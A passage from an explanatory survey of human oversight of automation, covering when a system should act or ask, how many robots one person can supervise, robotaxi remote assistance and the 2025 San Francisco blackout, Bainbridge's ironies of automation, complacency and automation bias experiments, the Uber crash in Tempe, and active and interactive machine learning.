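If an unwanted appointment is four times as bad as a wanted one is good, then $L = 4$, $B = 1$, and the program should act only when $p$ is above 0.8. Even a machine that is usually right may therefore do more harm than good on average by acting alone. At $p = 0.7$, the expected value of acting is 0.7 minus 1.2, a loss of 0.5.

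Now suppose that the program can ask first, and that the interruption reduces the user's benefit by $c$ whatever the answer. A user who wants the action says yes and gains $B$, while one who doesn't says no and avoids the loss. Asking is therefore worth $pB - c$. It is better than doing nothing when $p > c/B$, and better than acting when $p < 1 - c/L$. With $c = 0.2$, the program should do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.95, and act above 0.95. At $p = 0.9$, acting is worth 0.5 and asking 0.7, so the program should now ask in some cases where it would otherwise have acted. If $c$ rises above 0.8, asking is never the best choice.

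All this depends on $p$ being accurate. A program that reports 0.96 when the true figure is 0.7 will act when it should ask. Later work on deferral trains models to make this choice from data. The calculation also assumes that the user answers correctly and that every question is an equal burden. Those assumptions may be adequate for one person reading email, but a person supervising many machines has a queue of questions, so the burden of each one depends on which others are waiting.

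### How many machines one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on the neglect time $NT$, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time $IT$, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

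$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to ten others while it works, which makes the fan-out 11. Ferrell's moon arm could hardly work without attention, so its fan-out was close to one. A better inner loop raises the neglect time and therefore the fan-out.

The formula's answer of 11 robots is an upper limit, reached only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last. In practice, two may need help at once, and one has to wait. Suppose the averages stay the same, but the 11 robots need help at random times and the interactions vary randomly in length. A standard queueing model then predicts that a robot waits 4.3 minutes on average for the operator and spends almost a quarter of its time either waiting or getting help. With six robots, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes, but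 the operator is idle nearly half the time.

The formula also omits the time an operator who switches robots needs to work out what the new one is doing. Some requests are harder than others, and people need breaks. In 2008, Missy Cummings, an engineer who studied the control of multiple drones, and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to the formula, including the time a vehicle waits because the operator hasn't noticed it needs help. Even then, averages are a poor guide if something makes all the machines need help at once.

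### Robotaxis

Robotaxi companies now rely on a small number of people to assist many cars on public roads. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an odd road closure, it can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and answers a question or proposes a path. The car's software then checks the proposal and does the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The median one-way signal delay between a car and an assistance centre was 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

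That delay matters much less than if the assistants were steering, because the inner loop is in the car. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that its specialists cannot drive a truck remotely. If none of them answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's letter to the senator describes an exception, in which its operators may, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour. For those few moments the operator is back in a continuous loop, where delay reduces stability.

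Waymo's 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants work out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade report based on a newsletter, gives the same figure for Waymo and includes figures for Chinese companies. WeRide claimed 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony AI had 20. In Saudi Arabia, however, WeRide had only three vehicles per operator. The ratio apparently depends a good deal on where a company's cars drive.

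These staffing ratios don't measure fan-out, because some of Waymo's vehicles are parked or charging at any moment and its 70 assistants include a team that deals with collisions and the police. By the fan-out formula, 43 cars per person would require each car to run without help for 42 times as long as an interaction lasts, or 21 minutes if an interaction took 30 seconds. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they do. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

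Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the human attention an average ride can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock, working without a pause, could provide about 42 million seconds a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. That is too little for them to be secretly driving the whole fleet. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an assistant answers. The assistants also work as a pool, so the next free person takes the next request. Pooling shortens waits when cars run into trouble independently of one another.

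On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation before crossing. In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and explained that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until an assistant responds. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but conceded that a concentrated spike in requests had created a backlog and added to congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported from a later hearing that at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

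Spread evenly over those 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. If each had needed 30 seconds of attention, five or six assistants could have kept up. The count leaves out cars that got stuck, and some requests may have taken far longer than 30 seconds, but many requests arriving at once seems a more likely explanation than the total number. Some requests also made others harder to resolve, as a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, an assistant may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

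Waymo's phrase "advice, not control" is accurate about steering. But a car that waits for an answer at a dark junction can't proceed without one, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale and puts the assistant in the loop in the strict sense. The same car needs nobody's approval on the next lit street, so assigning a single level to "the Waymo system" would hide the situation in which it failed.

Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Every company had assured the senator that its software would reject dangerous advice. That is plausible when the suggested path has a cyclist in it, because the car can detect the cyclist, but less plausible when the car has requested help because its software cannot interpret the scene.

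After the blackout, Cummings, now at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Staff at California's utilities commission have since asked Waymo for more detail, and the company supplied procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions, according to the commission's August 2026 letter on a Waymo application (CPUC 2026).

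An operator that receives too many requests at once can add people, run fewer machines, or have the machines send requests less often. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will bring in more of them or make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo announced after the blackout that it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By Horvitz's reasoning, a long queue had made requests for help less worthwhile, and the company responded by letting its cars act in cases where they had previously sent one. Whether that is safer depends on how often the assistants had been catching mistakes at those junctions, which Waymo has not published.

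## How well people monitor automation, since the 1980s

A robotaxi's remote assistant usually gets a request when the car needs help. Noticing without a request that a machine is going wrong is harder. In the early 1980s Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this kind of monitoring was close to impossible, and later experiments support much of her argument.

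### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who once ran the plant by hand but has only watched it for years may control it like a beginner again. They may make the process swing back and forth, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their corrections are causing the swings. Takeovers also tend to happen when something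 has already gone wrong, so they require more skill than ordinary operation.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

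Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, which began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on long patrols. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. In a two-hour session, they missed roughly 15 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Bainbridge's claim goes somewhat beyond these figures, since the watchers still caught most of the signals, but their miss rate would be too high for monitoring a reactor.

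An alarm can monitor the system in place of a person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they notice, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

Finally, Bainbridge argued that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She added that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

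Bainbridge based her paper on other people's research, and her claim that skills fade with disuse was hard to test in working plants. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to testing it in medicine. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies, and compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. Still, the drop fits Bainbridge's claim, and it appeared within months of the AI's introduction.

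### Complacency

NASA's system for reporting aviation incidents used "complacency" to describe a pilot who stopped watching because they assumed, without justification, that all was well. Applying that term after an incident doesn't show that automation caused the lapse. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed to provide the first experimental evidence of how such complacency affects performance.

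*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a US Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the method in detail. Each of 24 adults used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed the fuel in several tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge faults, and the person had ten seconds to catch any that the computer missed. The computer always caught 14 faults per block for some people and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

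People with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while people with a constant computer stayed well below that. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

The surprise was that, within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 faults or 9. People apparently stopped looking because the computer was predictable, even when it was predictably bad. (With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.)

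The 1993 paper covers two experiments with 40 people in total. The gap between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This suggests that complacency is more a division of attention than laziness. Somebody with two other tasks looks less often at the one a computer is handling, which is sensible as long as the computer doesn't miss anything important. The result doesn't contradict Mackworth's, because his watchers had a single, much duller task.

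### Automation bias

People can side with a computer even after checking every instrument, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on it in 1999. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses an event because the automated aid didn't announce it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt despite better evidence.

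*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They tracked a target, reported when they passed points on a map and responded to gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

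| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Retellings often omit the last row. The aid added about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and removed about 6 on events where it failed, so the students were better off with it unless the errors it caused were nearly twice as serious as those it prevented, which they might well be in a cockpit. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

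Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots could have checked the message against five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

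Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make errors of omission or commission. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A plausible reason is that people can learn to question an instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the automation gives no alert.

Researchers have found similar effects among doctors in experiments with newer AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent.

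Language models also give fluent explanations for their suggestions. Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive either correct advice throughout or advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Mean diagnostic scores were 84.9 percent with correct advice and 73.3 percent with the errors, although all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. Both medical experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so part of each drop may just be the loss of useful help.

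### Loss of situation awareness

Someone who is paying attention and doesn't especially trust the computer may still be unable to take over because they lack an up-to-date understanding of what is happening. Engineers call this understanding situation awareness. Endsley divides it into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects people's awareness of a situation. People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, at levels of control ranging from fully manual to fully automated, and then the system failed. People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less of their awareness. Comprehension suffered more than perception. People had seen the information but had not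 worked out what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

Regaining that understanding takes time even when a driver knows a takeover is coming. In a paper on automated driving, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. A car on a motorway at 30 metres a second covers 450 metres in 15 seconds.

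Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how the degree of automation affects the people using it. On average, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness, and people performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were greatest once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Designers who want a person to be able to recover from failures therefore have some reason to let that person choose the action.

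Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off in their own simulator studies of nuclear plant operators, and they doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex plant from the kind of data used in the meta-analysis. Expert crews have procedures, colleagues and years of training, which laboratory volunteers usually lack. The average in the meta-analysis is useful for warning designers about the trade-off, but it is a poor predictor of performance in any particular control room.

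### Ten faults in ten thousand

Even a reviewer who stays alert and understands the task faces an arithmetical problem when faults are rare. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are faulty. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound actions. That produces 8 real alarms and about 500 false ones. With $b$ for the share of actions that are faulty, $h$ for the share of faults caught and $f$ for the share of sound actions wrongly flagged, the chance that an alarm is real is

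$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)} = \frac{8}{8 + 499.5} \approx 1.6\%$$

About 1 alarm in 63 is real. If each takes five minutes to investigate, the 508 alarms take 42 hours, or more than five hours for each fault found. Catching every fault would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 1.6 percent to 2 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would increase it to about 14 percent, so a reviewer in this position gains far more from raising fewer false alarms than from catching more faults.

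These numbers also give reviewers an incentive to approve actions without looking. Someone who approves all 10,000 this way is right 99.9 percent of the time, while a conscientious reviewer is right only about 95 percent. A manager who measures agreement with the final outcome, or cases closed per hour, will prefer the reviewer who doesn't look.

The 80 percent in the example may not hold either. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools in artificial pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. People who rarely find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there, and faults in the example are ten times rarer than tools were in the 1 percent condition.

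Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Operators then reasonably learn that the alarm is usually false, and may be slow to respond to a real one.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had one operator at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

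| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed its classification several times, among vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discarded her earlier path with each change |
| 1.2 | It determined that a collision was imminent, and a programmed one-second delay in braking began |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
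| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and repeatedly looked down towards it during the trip. She braked only after the impact, which happened at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the danger and the operator had a chance to intervene. But the system didn't alert the operator until the second was over. The 0.2-second warning was too short for any driver to act on, so the design depended on the operator already watching.

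Uber had removed two other protections. It disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving, to keep the two from interfering. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the footage.

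The Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. It also criticised the state of Arizona. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

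Complacency describes the operator's behaviour better than automation bias does. She was looking away from a quiet road in a car that normally drove itself. The computer had given her no wrong instruction, and she wasn't weighing its output against her own judgement. The experiments show that such lapses are predictable, which is a reason to design for them whether or not one holds her responsible.

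### What improves monitoring

Wickens, who helped write the 2014 meta-analysis, didn't think more automation always makes failures worse. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, written with Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), he pointed to an earlier analysis in which more automation had improved routine work without necessarily harming people's response to failures. The trade-off is an average across experiments, so there can be exceptions, and Wickens wanted to know what they had in common.

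Good displays may help people monitor automation. Wickens cited an experiment by David Kaber and colleagues in which people supervised a remote rover while the degree of automation changed. Sounds and visual cues that announced the changes improved performance and reduced the loss of situation awareness. Explanations of an AI's advice are less dependable. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed research on automation bias with AI and concluded that such explanations can also reinforce misplaced trust.

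Adaptive automation gives a task to the machine when the person is busy and hands it back later. Parasuraman and colleagues tried this in the Navy report with another 24 people, most of whom alternated between ten minutes of doing three tasks by hand and ten minutes with one task automated. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, although practice reduced the benefit. Their performance showed no lasting loss when the task came back. Ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so this is weak evidence about Bainbridge's operator, who has watched for years. In a later experiment, people who briefly took back the job of watching the gauges caught more of the automation's failures afterwards.

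The machine also needs signals for when to hand a task back, but a person who is only watching provides almost none. Researchers have tried measuring brain activity, heart rate and eye movements instead. Hancock and colleagues report that these measures can estimate workload accurately, but that the best method of adaptation was still an open question. A camera that detects when a driver looks away is cruder, but it would have been enough in Tempe if somebody had acted on it.

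Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies disagree even about whether partial automation in cars already on the road makes drivers look away more. The monitoring task differs between cars that make the driver steer now and then and cars that do not, so results from one kind may not apply to the other.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, practise on a simulator. She also recommended that automation fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. She argued that a plant should not exist if a fault can develop too fast for a person to respond, nobody can build a reliable automatic response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

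She was wary of the popular idea of keeping operators attentive by giving them more faults to find. If a designer makes the computer fail more often, operators will stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the aid. Airports found a way to give screeners more to find without making the machine fail. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. When Wolfe and his colleagues later gave searchers short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback, the searchers missed fewer of the rare ones.

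Replacing 90 sound actions among the 10,000 with planted faults would bring the total number of faults to 100. At the same rates, the reviewer would raise 575 alarms, about one in seven of which (80) would be for real or planted faults. The employer would also learn how many of the planted faults the reviewer caught, whereas a real fault that everyone misses may never be discovered. But the method tests the reviewer only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, and each planted fault has to be harmless if the reviewer lets it through.

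## People in the training cycle of classifiers, since the 1990s

A reviewer can stop a faulty action, but a machine that doesn't learn will repeat the mistake. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers began to study how people could improve a program rather than guard against its mistakes. Much of their work concerned classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as spam and wanted mail.

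### Labelling before the loop

Training a classifier usually takes a great deal of human work, but nobody is in the training cycle, because people label a large set of examples before engineers train the program on them. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced in 2009. They searched the web for thousands of nouns and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say whether each picture showed what the noun describes. Several workers voted on each picture, and the collection grew to about 14 million pictures. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million of them won the annual ImageNet contest. The network's five best guesses left out the right answer about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up.

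Rahwan calls labelling a simple form of human-in-the-loop machine learning. This uses the term loosely, because the ImageNet workers had finished before training began. They never saw the network's errors, so they couldn't spend more time on the kinds of picture it often misclassified.

Labelling a random sample in advance wastes effort when a category is rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, consider a topic that appears in one text out of 1,000 and a budget for labelling 500 texts. The chance that 500 random texts include no example is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61 percent, and a program can't learn to recognise a topic from counterexamples alone.

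### Letting the program choose

Lewis and Gale, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, let the program choose which texts the person should label. This is active learning, and their version, uncertainty sampling, repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the few examples that already have labels.
2. Use it to estimate, for every unlabelled text, the probability that the text is on the topic.
3. Ask the person to label the texts whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
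4. Add the answers to the labelled examples and train again, until the person stops.

Lewis and Gale tested their method on the titles of Associated Press news items, using 319,463 for training and 51,991 for testing. The program had to recognise ten topics, each of which appeared in at most half a percent of the titles. Each run began with three titles on the topic, and the program then requested labels for four more titles in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labelled titles. They scored the classifiers with $F = 2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and reaches 1 when both are perfect.

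| Topic | Share of titles | 999 titles, chosen as most uncertain | 999 titles, chosen as most likely on topic | All 319,463 titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box office | 0.10% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Burma | 0.16% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Dan Quayle | 0.25% | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Hostages | 0.49% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

On six of the ten topics, training on 999 titles that the classifier had been uncertain about produced a better classifier than training on the entire collection. Lewis and Gale were suspicious of this result because extra data shouldn't make a classifier worse. They thought their method of selecting informative words probably worked poorly on large training sets. Random sampling usually needed at least 100,000 titles to match fewer than 1,000 chosen for uncertainty, and in some cases it needed 500 times as many.

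The three starting titles make the saving look larger than it was. Someone labelling titles at random would have had to label roughly 600 to 4,600 of them to find three, depending on the topic. Also, the program looked up each label in the agency's own keywords instead of asking a person. The experiment therefore measured how few labels a program needs, but not how people cope with supplying them.

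### Seven labels or a hundred

The problem of finding a boundary on a line, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) use in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, shows why a few well-chosen labels can be enough. Suppose a spam filter has scored every message between 0 and 1, the scores are evenly spread, and the filter has to find the score $t$ above which every message is spam.

It asks the user about a message that scores 0.5. If the user says it is spam, $t$ must be lower, so the filter asks about a message at 0.25. Each answer halves the interval in which $t$ can lie, and after $k$ answers the interval is $2^{-k}$ wide. To misfile at most 1 percent of messages, the filter needs

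$$2^{-k} \le 0.01, \qquad k \ge \log_2 100 \approx 6.6$$

so seven labels are enough. Wherever in the remaining interval the filter puts its threshold, it misfiles at most 1 message in 128.

Most random labels add no information. Once the user has labeled a message scored 0.6 as spam, the filter learns nothing from a spam label on a message scored 0.9. If the filter sets its threshold at the lowest-scoring spam it has seen, its average error after $n$ random labels is about $1/n$, so an average error of 1 percent takes about 100 labels. Reaching 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300, since $0.99^{n}$ has to fall below 0.05. The advantage of choosing which messages to label grows with the accuracy required. According to Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning*, a problem of this kind that needs a million random labels needs only about 20 chosen ones.

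### Why the saving shrinks

The filter can halve the interval safely only if every answer is right. If the user mislabels one message in ten, the chance that all seven answers are correct is $0.9^7$, or 48 percent. After one wrong answer, the search continues in an interval that doesn't contain $t$. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises the chance of success to about 94 percent, but the filter then needs 35 labels. The 94 percent figure also assumes that mistakes are independent. The messages closest to the boundary are often the ones people find ambiguous, and someone who misjudges one may well misjudge it the same way five times.

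Dasgupta gives a general limit for problems in which no classifier is perfect. Let $\nu$ be the error of the best available classifier, $\varepsilon$ the extra error one will tolerate, and $d$ a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. When $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\nu$, the number of labels needed grows roughly as

$$\text{random: } \frac{d\,\nu}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{chosen: } \frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

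If the best classifier errs on 10 percent of cases and the goal is to come within 1 percentage point of that error rate, training takes $1000d$ labels when the examples are drawn at random and $100d$ when they are chosen, ignoring constants. Choosing the examples therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of ten, rather than exponentially as in the spam example.

The examples the program chooses for labeling are also a biased sample. In one of Dasgupta's illustrations, 90 percent of the data lie in two large groups at the ends of a line, and a first random sample is likely to miss a small group between them. If it does, the program infers that group's label without checking it and requests labels only near a boundary elsewhere. It settles on a threshold with 5 percent error, although another has 2.5 percent, and more labels don't help because none come from the missed group.

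Cohn and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the outline of two separate triangles by requesting labels for selected points. The first sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle, and after ten rounds of requests the network had still missed it. They then trained two networks on the same labels. One classified as much of the space as positive as the labels allowed, the other as little as possible, and the program requested labels only for points that the two classified differently. On a realistic task, predicting whether an electrical grid was at risk of overload, this method reduced error modestly. With 2,500 examples, 2,000 of them chosen in a single round, the error was 4.21 percent, compared with 4.82 percent for random examples.

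A poor first model can also delay learning. When Lewis and Gale's three starting titles were unrepresentative, the program took much longer to find more titles on the topic. With more than two categories, "most uncertain" becomes ambiguous. One text might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three categories, and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first is more uncertain if measured by the gap between the top two probabilities, but the second is more uncertain if measured by the highest probability alone.

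Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, measured how much of the benefit remained with newer models. They used four text classification tasks and two tasks of finding names in text. Each model chose a fifth of the available examples by uncertainty, and they compared its score with that of the same model trained on as many random examples. Over the 16 combinations of model and task, the change ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.8, with an average gain of about half a point. (As in 1994, the labels already existed and nobody was asked anything.)

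Training examples selected for one model don't necessarily suit another. One type of neural network classified 67.2 percent of movie reviews correctly after training on random examples, but 65.1 percent after training on examples selected by an older type of classifier. This matters because people often keep using a labelled data set long after they have replaced the model that selected its examples.

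Differences between the categories may help explain the contrast between half a point and a 500-fold saving. Half of the movie reviews were positive and half negative, so a random sample contained plenty of both. Lewis and Gale's topics were so rare that much of their saving probably came from finding any examples of them. Someone deciding whether to use active learning should therefore first ask how rare the category is.

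### Drawing trees and painting pixels

In active learning, a person answers the program's queries. *Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, describes a program that let people build the classifier themselves. It plotted the training examples on two attributes at a time, with a colour for each category. The user drew a line around a cluster of one colour, which split the data into two parts, then chose another pair of attributes to split each part further. This produced a decision tree, a series of tests that leads to a category.

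People who knew nothing about the subject of the data could often draw good classifiers this way, without help from a learning algorithm. They succeeded when a few attributes were enough to predict the category, but standard algorithms did better when it depended on many attributes acting together. This is partly because a flat plot shows only two attributes at a time. Suppose an item belongs to a category when an even number of its three yes-or-no attributes are true. In a plot of any two of them, the colours are evenly mixed everywhere, so the user has nothing to draw around.

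In *Interactive machine learning* (2003), Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen presented Crayons, a program for interface designers who wanted a camera to recognise something, such as a hand, but didn't know how to program image processing. The designer painted a few strokes in one colour on skin and in another on the background. Crayons trained a classifier from these strokes, coloured the whole picture to show the classifier's guesses, and let the designer paint over the mistakes.

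A page of the paper, reproduced in Knox's *Interactive Machine Learning* course slides, shows a designer training a skin detector in three rounds. After the first strokes, the classifier labeled too much of the hand as background. The designer painted some of the skin it had missed, and it then labeled some of the background as skin. One more correction produced a usable detector. The designer chose what to label by looking at the errors, so no formula for uncertainty was needed.

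This only works if training is fast. Fails and Olsen observed that training time matters little in classical machine learning as long as it isn't too many days, whereas a designer with a brush is waiting for the next picture. Crayons computed more than 150 features for each pixel and had to automatically select the few that mattered, usually between 3 and 15. Designers typically produced around 100,000 labelled pixels, because one stroke covers many. Fails and Olsen evaluated two training algorithms, but the hand example is a demonstration and doesn't show how well designers generally do. Crayons also didn't suggest which pixels to paint or when to stop. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a later thesis from the same university, tested seven active learning techniques for making such suggestions.

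Interactive correction can create more work than it saves. *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman, 2020) describes a program that helps analysts trace the outlines of lakes on satellite and aerial images. It proposes the next few points of the outline, the analyst drags any wrong ones into place, and the program learns from the corrections. With no earlier training data, it placed 84 percent of points correctly on four sets of four images. It tries to stop each round at about two wrong points to avoid overloading the analyst. On one lake in Washington state, however, the shoreline stayed in much the same place for the first three images and had receded in the fourth. The program had overfitted to the old position, and its confidence in its predictions was too high. Michael and colleagues describe an analyst who gets ten proposed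 points, eight of them wrong, and would have finished sooner by hand.

### Treating people as teachers

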